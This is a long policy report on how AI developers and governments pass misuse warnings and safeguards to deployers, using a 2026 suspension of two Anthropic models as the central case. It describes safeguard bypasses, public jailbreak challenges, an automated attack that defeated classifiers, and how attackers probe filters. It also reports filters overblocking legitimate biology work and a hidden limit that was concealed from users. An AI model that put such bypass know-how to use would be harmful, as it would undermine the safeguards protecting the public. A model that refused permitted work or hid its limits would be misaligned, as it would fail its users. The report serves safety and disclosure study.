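| Date (2026) | What happened | What customers learned |
|---|---|---|
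| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Fable 5 was available to them |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm in Washington | Anthropic received a government directive to cut off foreign nationals | The same day, that both models were off for everyone and Anthropic's other models were unaffected |
| 26 June | The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected organisations | Fable 5 was still unavailable |
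| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifted the controls | Fable 5 would return the next day |
| 1 July | Access began to return | They could use the model again |

The directive was based on export control law, which restricts sending sensitive technology to foreigners. It covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known use of export control powers against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Free Press Journal notes that the directive took effect immediately, and that Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't check nationalities.

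Customers learned the government's reason second-hand, from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to the statement, the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in computer security. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said that other public models could find them without any bypass. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that the company had received details of the bypass only verbally and believed the order rested on a misunderstanding.

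Anthropic had an interest in calling the bypass minor, and the government published nothing that would let outsiders check. Fortune (2026) reported that when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks with Anthropic ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests. His statement does not explain what had been wrong. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic could have agreed because the weakness was serious, or because it needed its product back even though the weakness was minor.

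A company that had put Fable 5 into its product on 9 June needed to review three days of use if the bypass was serious, but only had to deal with an outage if it was trivial. A tear line could have settled which applied in two sentences, one on the kind of misuse and one on whether past use needed checking.

The outage created a lot of work for companies that used the models. National Law Review advised them to look for every internal tool that might call the models, including tools that switch to the newest model automatically, and to consider whether foreign employees or contractors could reach the models indirectly. A small company with several non-citizens on its staff would have had to consider its own engineers' access as well as its customers'.

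After the episode, Anthropic began developing a common scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. According to Quartz (2026), the scale would rate how much a bypass adds to what a person can do, how many kinds of task it affects, how easily it could be turned into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic wants developers and governments to be able to discuss the risk of each bypass in the same terms. Deployers could use the scores too, because a notice could rate a bypass high for added capability and low for the range of tasks affected without revealing how it works. The scores would be more believable if someone other than the affected developer assigned them, and publishing even a low score for discoverability would risk drawing attention to the bypass.

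### Partners the government chooses

The government also influenced who could use another company's model. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with such access and finds no published criteria for choosing them.

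A company that wants to join such a list therefore doesn't know what it has to prove. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the system opaque and "almost vibes-based". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried about retaliation against companies in conflict with the current administration. Tom's Hardware says this worry has a real basis, since the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and Anthropic had sued.

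The government has a reason to help choose trusted partners, because it may know from intelligence that an applicant is a front, which a developer could not discover from registration papers. But that justifies letting it reject particular applicants more than letting it draw up the whole list in private. The Federation of American Scientists wants the standards agency NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, which would let smaller organisations see whether they qualify. Even with such criteria, the order offers trusted partners early access to models but does not guarantee that they will hear about misuse.

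### The framework that stayed unpublished

On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not describe its contents or say who had seen it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* notes that the order made the tests classified, but not the framework. An official answered that being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

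That is true of sensitive unclassified information in general. But the official did not say whether publication would help attackers, expose a company's secrets or merely restrict the government's choices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the White House met them and other large companies on 4 August, and that the administration did not plan to publish the result.

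Nolan's sources said the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but that it doesn't clearly define either condition. It appears to leave out open models. Some people thought this would help smaller laboratories by sparing them a review. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Companies working with open models did not know whether they could submit one.

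Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to officials on 3 August. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, they asked how the government would decide that a model was a security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, which is much like asking for a tear line. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push customers towards Chinese ones.

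A commentator at Semafor partly defended the secrecy. He argued that there is little to hide in the way of a standard, because nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the practical use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would reasonably keep private. This is a fair argument for keeping test results secret, but it doesn't explain why a developer can't read the rules for submitting a model.

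The criticism continued in September, when a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

De Mooy proposes a compromise based on export controls. For decades, the government has published technical limits, such as encryption key lengths and computer performance, so that companies can work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the kinds of AI capability that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret.

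Choosing the published limit is harder for AI. One candidate is the amount of computation used in training, for which European law uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and an earlier American federal rule used 10²⁶. Developers can calculate this before training begins, but they can also stay just below the limit. More efficient methods or later training can also make a model more dangerous without crossing it. De Mooy would therefore use computation only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

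She would also publish yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and promptly tell the public when a review leads to a restriction and why. This part would help deployers most. Campus Technology notes that customers currently won't know which tests the government ran or what counted as a pass. With published outcomes, Larkbench could at least see that Model M had been released under conditions and ask its host what they were. It still wouldn't learn what misuse looks like in its own product, because a threshold concerns the model, not its users.

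### Clearing more people or writing more for the uncleared

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where government and the leading AI companies would exchange classified information. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, thinks the next crisis may be biological and that existing channels are better suited to cyber attacks. The centre would start with biological risks, run classified tests of models, and combine intelligence about attackers with what companies see on their services.

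The exchange would go both ways. Companies would report suspicious patterns, dangerous requests and test findings, but not identifiable user logs or proprietary information. Officials could not use the reports to punish the companies. Hersman also wants legal protection for sharing. Export control law can make a company liable for passing on weapons-related findings even when they aren't classified, so it becomes safer to say nothing.

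She acknowledges that clearing company staff is slow and that the cleared group would stay small and limited to American citizens. Her centre would have a core of cleared experts and give others one-time access to particular secrets. She considers it neither realistic nor appropriate to circulate secrets widely inside AI companies, so she calls tear lines and scheduled downgrading "essential".

More clearances would not solve this for deployers. CISA estimates 550 requests a year for the private-sector clearance programme. At that rate, if a model had 10,000 deployers and the programme served nobody else, clearing one person at each would take about 18 years.

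| Deployer | What more clearances would do | What more unclassified text would do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host that also trains models | Let a few American staff see the evidence | Give it something to forward to customers |
| Large bank or power company | Perhaps clear one or two people | Reach its security staff |
| State university | Help only staff with a government sponsor | Reach it, though it may have to release the text on request |
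| Larkbench | Nothing directly | Reach it if the host or developer forwards the text |
| Deployer outside the United States | Nothing | Reach it if export rules allow |

One clear advantage of clearances is that a cleared engineer can question the evidence. If officials had shown the full case against Fable 5 to several cleared people from different companies, those people might have resolved the dispute before customers lost access. An engineer who knows the evidence can also design a better filter, which can protect deployers who never see the reason for it. Anthropic and American nuclear officials used this approach for questions about nuclear weapons.

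Unclassified text reaches far more deployers, but its writers have to assume that attackers will read it too. They may remove so much detail that only "be alert to misuse" remains, which no one can act on. To write well for deployers, they also need to know what a deployer can see and change, and an intelligence analyst may never have met a deployer.

The fusion centre could do both jobs if it had a duty to write for people outside it. ODNI's directive already requires a tear line with most threat reports whose circulation the originating agency controls. The centre could adopt the same rule and attach to every misuse finding either an unclassified text for deployers or a written reason why none was possible. Its cleared staff from hosts could suggest the wording, as agencies requesting a tear line already can. They couldn't tell Larkbench what they had read, but they could point out that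 Larkbench can search for "newly founded research firms" but not for "hostile actors".

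## Passing on the protection without the reason for it

A cleared engineer's filter can protect Larkbench's customers without revealing the classified finding behind it. A developer can build filters the same way from hazardous test results that no government has classified. This works less well the more the deployer has to run, configure or explain.

### From automatic filters to limits on capability

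Larkbench has the least to do when the developer runs the filter. For example, every request to Fable 5 passes through classifiers, small AI systems that sort text into categories. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that if a classifier detects a blocked subject in one of Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answers instead. The classifiers also check the files and search results that the model reads.

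Larkbench could also run its own classifier between its customers and the model. Meta's Llama Guard comes with a list of harmful categories, including indiscriminate weapons, so a deployer can use it without writing rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released for download in October 2025, instead applies a policy that the deployer writes. Larkbench could use it to allow routine work with bacteria, but its two biologists would have to define the dangerous work, unless the developer wrote the policy for them in broad terms that didn't mention the weakness it has found.

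Default settings and usage rules require less skill. In Anthropic's apps, the switch to a weaker model is on by default. If a user turns it off, the conversation pauses instead, and the block remains. This is good design because users can change the setting without removing the safeguard. OpenAI asks companies in its developer documentation to send a scrambled user identifier with every request, so that OpenAI can cut off one user instead of the whole company. Larkbench could follow that rule without knowing what behaviour OpenAI is looking for.

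Since realistic test requests are too hazardous to send out, a deployer needs another way to check that a safeguard works. Antivirus makers solved part of this problem long ago by agreeing on a harmless file that all their programs detect. Detecting it shows that the protection is switched on, but not that it works well. To measure how well a safeguard works, someone else can keep the test requests and run them for the deployer. The US Energy Department and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched a service of this kind in April 2026. Utilities, grid operators and their suppliers upload AI models and test them against attacks, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. The service measures how easily an attacker can manipulate a model or make it leak information, not how much the model would help a poisoner. A similar service for biology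 could tell Larkbench that its filter had missed 3 of 50 dangerous requests without revealing any of the requests.

Finally, a developer can limit who gets which capability, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos 5 for a smaller group. Everyone else gets the safer version, whether or not they know what makes the other one dangerous. Anthropic's safeguards plan already combined real-time classifiers with exemptions for some users in May 2025, and these exemptions work like the trusted access programmes.

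### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented attempt to turn secret knowledge into a safeguard concerns nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, maintains the country's nuclear stockpile. Its experts can tell whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct, but they can't explain why to an uncleared company. In April 2024 they began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models would reveal dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), they worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

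After a year of tests, the agency and the company began building a classifier together. Anthropic describes the process:

1. NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.
2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from example prompts that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some benign.
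4. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels.
5. Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the cycle.

NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic's team. Anthropic does not specify the level, so the list may still be classified. Because the prompts were artificial, NNSA could keep its secrets and Anthropic did not have to hand over its users' conversations.

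In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. It labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These are Anthropic's figures, and NNSA does not appear to have published its own.

All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so harmful prompts must have made up about 73 percent of the test (the 3.8 percent overall error rate divided by the 5.2 percent miss rate on harmful prompts). An Anthropic spokesperson said the test had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. A test of 300 would have had about 80 benign prompts and about 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed about 11.

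Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of benign conversations would have a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 80. Small differences in the false alarm rate matter because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear physics is harmless. If 10 in 100,000 nuclear conversations were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms to catch nine or ten real cases.

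The test may also overstate the detection rate. The artificial prompts were based on NNSA's examples, so a danger NNSA had not thought of would probably be missing from both the classifier and the test. Anthropic does not say whether the final figures come from prompts it had kept out of the earlier rounds.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of real conversations as an experiment. It flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier performed well but published no detection or false alarm rate for real use. A detection rate would be hard to get, since nobody knows how many dangerous conversations it missed.

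Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the project security theatre. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This is a serious objection, but it assumes that a model can do harm only by repeating a secret, when it might also help someone find and combine public facts. NNSA's tests should show whether Claude could do that for weapons, but the results are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier removes a large danger or a negligible one.

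Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. Its spokesperson told FedScoop that those developers could easily implement the tool. The offer was for developers, so a deployer such as Larkbench would benefit only by renting a model whose developer had accepted it.

There is little sign that any developer did. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) on nuclear security, published that January, lists classifiers among the possible safeguards but mentions no company that has adopted this one. The Forum also focused on a different problem, the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian plants, partly because companies could study it without highly classified information. Even on that problem, it found that secrecy makes it hard for developers to design tests and set thresholds.

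The Forum's findings also suggest that a list of indicators works less well when no single conversation looks dangerous. Experts told the Forum that it can be difficult to find knowledge in this field that is harmful in isolation. Someone planning to sabotage a plant, for example, might ask about its layout, suppliers and staff. Larkbench has the same difficulty with its false laboratories, which stand out because of who is asking rather than how the question is worded.

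The partnership soon became uncertain. In early 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military use, and gave them six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson then said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Neither side appears to have published later test results or said what became of the classifier. If the NNSA stopped advising, Anthropic could keep running the classifier but would have trouble updating it for dangers that only people with clearances understand.

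### Rented and downloadable models

The developer of a rented model can repair a safeguard without telling deployers anything. When Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Deployers did not have to install the classifier, but it affects them because it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The 99 percent figure applies to one known technique and does not show how well the classifier blocks others.

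An update may also reach some deployers later than others. On 6 August, Anthropic changed its biology classifier on its own services, with the hosting services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "to follow". Those words were still on a help page that Anthropic had updated with September information, though they may have been out of date. The change relaxed the filter, so any delay meant more refusals for the hosts' customers. If an update instead closed a dangerous gap, a delay of several weeks would let attackers switch to the services that still had it.

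The developer of a downloadable model loses this control on the day of release. OpenAI warns in its model card for gpt-oss, a pair of models it released for download in August 2025, that it cannot add safeguards or withdraw access afterwards. Deployers may need to build their own replacements for the protections in OpenAI's service. Meta similarly tells companies to use its Llama models only as part of a system with further safeguards, and offers Llama Guard for this purpose.

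| | Rented model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| New weakness found | Developer changes the filter on its own service; hosts may follow later | Developer publishes advice, a new filter or a new version |
| What the deployer must do | Usually nothing | Hear about it, install it and test it |
| What an attacker can do | Try the filter under the developer's eye | Study a copy in private, or run the model without any filter |

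A published filter is still useful. If Larkbench ran a downloadable model on its own computers, its customers would reach the model only through Larkbench's software and couldn't remove the filter. Llama Guard would therefore protect against a dishonest customer, though not against someone who runs their own copy of the model. But Larkbench would have to find out about each update and decide whether it was urgent, and urgency is hard to judge if the developer can't say what the update is for.

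A developer can also build some protection into the model before releasing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts on dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model resisted attempts to restore that knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, and the filtering caused no observed loss in unrelated abilities. But the model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it during use. The Frontier Model Forum considers the method promising but its effectiveness an open question. The method's main advantage for deployers is that they have nothing to install, configure or switch off.

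### What an attacker learns by probing

Each time a filter blocks a request, it reveals something about what the developer is guarding against. Anthropic openly lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the subjects that Fable 5's classifiers block. This list reveals little, because anyone could guess that a developer would guard those subjects. A filter that blocked only one laboratory technique would reveal more, because an attacker who found that out would know which technique the developer feared.

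Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that it considers probably harmless. This ["safety margin"] is meant to catch more harmful requests and make minor bypasses less useful. It should also make probing less informative, because the edge of a wide blocked area is a poor guide to the secret inside it. The drawback is that legitimate users have harmless requests blocked.

Probing is also riskier on a rented model. The developer can notice and close an account that sends hundreds of similar requests. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for some requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model answers. Someone with a copy of the classifier could test it in private for little more than the cost of running it. That is a good reason not to release the nuclear classifier for download, even if the list behind it contains no secrets.

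Anthropic tested such filters in February 2025 by inviting the public to attack a version of Claude guarded by classifiers. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations with it, and four of them passed every level of the challenge, one with a single technique that worked on every level. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that defeated both Anthropic's classifiers and one guarding OpenAI's GPT-5 without inside knowledge of either. The attack was blocked many times before it succeeded, so they recommended looking for patterns across many requests.

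These results show that determined attackers can sometimes get through. For a safeguard built on a classified finding, it matters more whether an attacker could work out from a filter what its builders knew. These results don't address that question, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that does.

### Deployers and rules they do not understand

In the invented example of the plant virus, a Larkbench programmer lowered a filter's sensitivity because he didn't know what it was for. Nobody appears to have measured how often real deployers of AI models do this. The closest evidence comes from hospitals. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the alerts. Such alerts usually give a reason,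 so an explanation alone would not have kept the Larkbench programmer from touching the filter, which would also have had to be seldom wrong.

Deployers can also make mistakes without switching anything off. A company that builds Fable 5 into its own product has to set up the switch to a weaker model itself. Until it does, a blocked request returns a technically successful response with a code for why it stopped. If Larkbench's software checked only for errors, a customer might see an empty page where a protocol should be. The block might have been triggered by a paper on toxins that he uploaded earlier rather than by his question. A programmer who didn't know this could spend days looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

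Even specialists had trouble with this arrangement. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes people who tried to measure Fable 5's abilities with Anthropic's programming tool. The tool recorded each switch to the weaker model in a separate log, not in the answer, so they had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

Some large companies will soon take on the more demanding task of reviewing possible misuse themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that looks for misuse in records kept in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says more than 100 customers helped develop it and that it will arrive in phases from the autumn. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack. Anthropic runs the detection, but its employees do not review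 what the system flags. Many of these customers have rules about who may read legal or medical material, and their own staff are already trained to handle it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

That training covers confidentiality, not biological weapons. Detection can work without an explanation, but a bank employee reviewing a flagged conversation about fermentation will probably dismiss it unless she has some idea of why the system flagged it. Anthropic could tell her the general subject, how serious the flag is, what to check in the account and whom to call, without describing the threat itself.

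Larkbench's programmer needed about the same amount of information. A label reading "This filter guards against biological misuse. Please report false alarms to us instead of changing the setting" reveals almost nothing to an attacker. He would have learned from it that the setting mattered and had another way to handle the complaint.

### Legitimate users who are blocked

Fable 5 shows how a cautious filter can block legitimate work. Anthropic released the model in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Most of the benefit went to everyday health questions, schoolwork and clinical tasks.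 Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology, so Larkbench would be paying for a model that refuses much of its customers' work.

The 85 percent drop is hard to interpret without a starting point, because the share of biology questions blocked might have fallen from 80 percent to 12, or from 20 to 3. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful material, but it gives no figure for how much gets through. The computer security figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60 percent fewer false alarms, but some of that reduction comes from a rule change that allows the model to look for software flaws, rather than from a more accurate filter.

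*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* includes users' complaints about the blocks. An immunologist wrote that the word "cancer" set off the biology filter, and others reported trouble with a security architect's CV. One person asked Anthropic to allow the model in laboratory management systems that do no research, which is close to what Larkbench sells. Satisfied users had no reason to post, so these complaints can't show how common the problem was.

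These users knew that a filter had been applied, but Anthropic chose to hide another Fable 5 safeguard from users at launch, one against work on rival frontier models. After criticism from open-source researchers and AI safety experts, the company decided to make it visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026).

A developer that needs to limit an answer should refuse openly, even if it gives no reason beyond the general subject. Concealing the limit makes a filter harder to probe, but a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is limited on purpose or bad at the task, and has nothing to appeal against. In a laboratory this could be dangerous, because a scientist might follow a deliberately weakened protocol, believing it was the model's best.

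No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tracked what legitimate users do after an unexplained block. Some probably rephrase the question or give up. Others may move to a downloadable model with no filter, and the developer can then no longer monitor them or any attackers who do the same.

Better classifiers will not remove the problem entirely, because a virologist and an impostor can ask the same question in the same words. Anthropic has begun to use what it calls ["account trust signals"], which could let a filter treat the two differently. But if Larkbench sends all its customers' requests through one account, the signals describe Larkbench, not the virologist. Larkbench would have to send an identifier for each customer and tell the developer which customers it had checked.

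## When to warn and through which channel

Once the developer has written a notice and confirmed Larkbench's address, it has to decide when to send the notice and who should deliver it. Computer security has a routine for the timing called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and delays publication while the maker works on a fix.

### Coordinated disclosure step by step

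Suppose an outside tester, not the developer's own staff, had found the way round Model M's biology safeguard. The routine has five steps:

1. **Private report.** On 28 April the tester sends the developer the working inputs and tells nobody else. They agree on an embargo, which keeps the finding private until a set date or until a fix is ready.
2. **Confirmation.** The developer repeats the test, gets the same result and searches its records. It finds that a few people have been exploiting the weakness since 1 April.
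3. **Fix.** Engineers start retraining the filter and expect to finish on 14 May.
4. **Notice to those affected.** The developer tells the hosts and deployers of Model M what to do. With ordinary software, this notice usually comes together with the fix, because the advice is to install it.
5. **Publication.** After 14 May the developer and the tester publish what happened, and the tester gets credit for the discovery.

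If the maker doesn't answer, or several makers' products have the same flaw, a coordinator can step in. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for software since 1988.

If someone who finds a software flaw promises to keep it secret indefinitely, the maker has little reason to hurry. The CERT Coordination Center therefore normally publishes flaws after 45 days, and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally publishes after 90 days. Both make exceptions, but they may publish before a fix exists.

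Companies that build on other people's software often receive fixes late. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial meant to help them, in which it publicly names the maker and the product about a week after reporting a flaw but gives no technical detail. Larkbench is in a similar position to those companies, but this kind of notice would work badly for AI models. Announcing that "Model M has an unrepaired weakness" would help neither attackers nor defenders, because that is probably true of every model. Adding the word "biology" would make the notice useful to both groups.

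### What changes with AI models

Unlike patching software, retraining a filter usually only makes a bypass less likely to work, as with Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs on a related problem, AI agents that use access they should not have. He points out that in such cases there is no patch to issue or vulnerability identifier to publish.

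Most publicly known software flaws get a standard number, so two companies can tell whether they are discussing the same one. The first notice about Model M had no such identifier. If Larkbench received a second notice in June, it couldn't tell whether the May repair had failed or someone had found a new weakness.

An embargo that lasts "until a fix is ready" might also never end. The developer and the tester can avoid this by agreeing at the start what will count as a fix. They might require the new filter to stop 95 of 100 dangerous test inputs, including variations that the engineers did not use in training, and set a date to reconsider if it can't.

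A weakness may also affect several companies' models, as the AI Security Institute's automated attack showed. If one developer repairs its filter and publishes the next day, it exposes every competitor that hasn't finished its own repair. The developers therefore need a common publication date, and the slowest company effectively sets it. They also need someone to work out which models have the weakness, which means testing the attack on models whose developers may not know about it yet.

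No publication date is safe for every copy of a downloadable model, because old copies stay in use. Releasing the fix can reveal the weakness, because an attacker can compare how the old and new versions behave. Warning deployers of these models a few days early would help, but the developer often doesn't know who they are.

### Whether to warn before the fix

Larkbench can check its new accounts before the filter is ready, so it can use a notice earlier than most software users could. But if the notice leaks, more people will try to exploit the weakness while it still works. Whether it is riskier to warn early or to wait depends partly on how long the filter will take.

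Take the harm from one day of current misuse as one unit. Suppose a detailed notice would let deployers prevent half of that harm. Suppose also that the notice has a 40 percent chance of leaking after five days, and that a leak would quadruple the misuse. A vaguer notice would prevent only 20 percent of the harm, but a leak would increase misuse by only half. With these invented numbers, the expected harm before the fix is:

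| | Fix in 12 days | Fix in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 12 | 100 |
| Detailed notice | 10.2 | 107 |
| Vaguer notice | 10.7 | 95.2 |

With the detailed notice and the 12-day wait, the harm is 6 units if the notice stays private. If it leaks, the harm is 16.5 units, with 2.5 in the first five days and 14 in the other seven. Weighted by the chance of a leak, the expected harm is 10.2 units.

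A detailed notice is best when the fix is close, because a leak has little time to do damage. If the fix is 100 days away, attackers have 95 days to use what they read, and a detailed notice does more harm than sending none. A developer that doesn't expect a fix soon should therefore include only details it could accept attackers reading.

The example assumes that people are already exploiting the weakness. If only the tester knows about it, an early notice prevents nothing until someone else discovers it, so the developer should usually wait. The search for real attempts in step 2 therefore helps determine when to warn, and the developer should do it within days of the report.

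### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre, announced in January 2018, were design flaws in computer processors that could let one program read another's data. They affected most modern computers and were a particular concern for cloud hosts, which run different customers' programs on the same machine.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Project Zero told the processor companies Intel, AMD and Arm |
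| Second half of 2017 | Other researchers found the flaws independently; a limited group of large companies prepared repairs |
| Late December 2017 | The makers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, learned of the flaws |
| 2 January 2018 | The Register, a technology news site, reported that a serious processor flaw existed |
| 3 January 2018 | The companies and researchers published, six days before the agreed date |
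| 22 January 2018 | Intel told customers to stop installing some of its repairs, which were making computers restart |

Intel later told Congress that it had informed only companies that could help it protect users. These included the largest cloud hosts, and Amazon could announce on 3 January that nearly all the computers it rented out were already protected. DigitalOcean, a smaller host, complained that Intel's strict embargo had limited its ability to understand the impact. Scaleway, Packet and other small hosts set up a chat channel to share what they found out. Their customers faced the same flaws as Amazon's, but these hosts had days to prepare, while Amazon had months.

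The American government's computer emergency team also learned of the flaws from the news. Intel said it had not warned the team because it had seen no sign of attacks. The CERT Coordination Center, which advises other organisations on such flaws, had no advance notice either. It first advised people to replace their processors, but soon withdrew the advice.

The short list may still have achieved its main purpose. Nobody has shown that attackers used the flaws in the seven months before publication, and telling hundreds of small hosts would have created hundreds more chances of a leak. The secret came out partly because Linux developers repaired the flaws in public, and outsiders noticed that they were making large, unexplained changes in a hurry.

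Intel's rule leaves out organisations that can't help with the repair but can reduce the harm while others work on it. Larkbench is one, and so is a small host that could watch for a particular kind of account. A developer can tell them the signs of misuse without revealing the method. This was harder with Meltdown because there was little a host could usefully watch for.

A host can also prepare to install something without knowing why. In October 2022, the makers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, announced a week ahead that they would repair a critical flaw on 1 November. They gave no details, but companies of every size could schedule staff for the day. The drawback was a week of speculation about a flaw that the makers had downgraded by the time they published the repair. A similar message could go privately to hosts of AI models, asking each, for example,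 to have an engineer ready on 14 May to install a new filter.

### Channels that a deployer can use

Most existing channels carry warnings about hacking, or connect developers with each other. The table gives their state in autumn 2026.

| Channel | Can Larkbench join? | Would it hear about misuse of Model M? | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' public threat reports | No need to | Yes, but often late | Anthropic and OpenAI publish them |
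| Direct notices | Yes, as a customer | Yes, if someone has its address | Depends on each developer and host |
| Frontier Model Forum exchange | No | Only indirectly | Six companies in May 2026 |
| Sector information-sharing centres | Probably, in its own field | Only if a developer sends the warning in | Running |
| Planned government-backed AI centre | Unknown | Unknown | No launch apparent |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Unknown | Possibly | Draft from August 2026 |
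| Automated Indicator Sharing | Yes | No, it covers hacking | 105 participants in 2024 |
| Gold Eagle | It can report software flaws | No, it covers software flaws | Launched in July 2026 |

**Public reports and direct notices.** Anyone can read a developer's threat reports, but the developer usually writes them after closing the accounts concerned. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a large hacking campaign that used its Claude models, and it described the campaign publicly on 13 November. During the first ten days of its investigation, it notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate. These were presumably the hackers' targets, not companies that had built products on Claude. Two months is fast for a public account of an investigation, but too slow for a deployer that needs to check its new accounts.

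A direct notice can be sent only to deployers of the affected model, and before the fix, but many of them may not receive it or read it in time. If 80 percent of hosts forward a notice promptly, 90 percent of the addresses work and 60 percent of recipients read it in time, only 43 percent of deployers can act on it (again with invented numbers). A host could improve this by asking for a named safety contact when a deployer opens an account and by sending a test message once a year. It should also ask recipients to acknowledge real notices, so that the developer knows which deployers to telephone.

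In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information on weaknesses in advanced models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The group is small enough to share the most dangerous material, including working bypasses.

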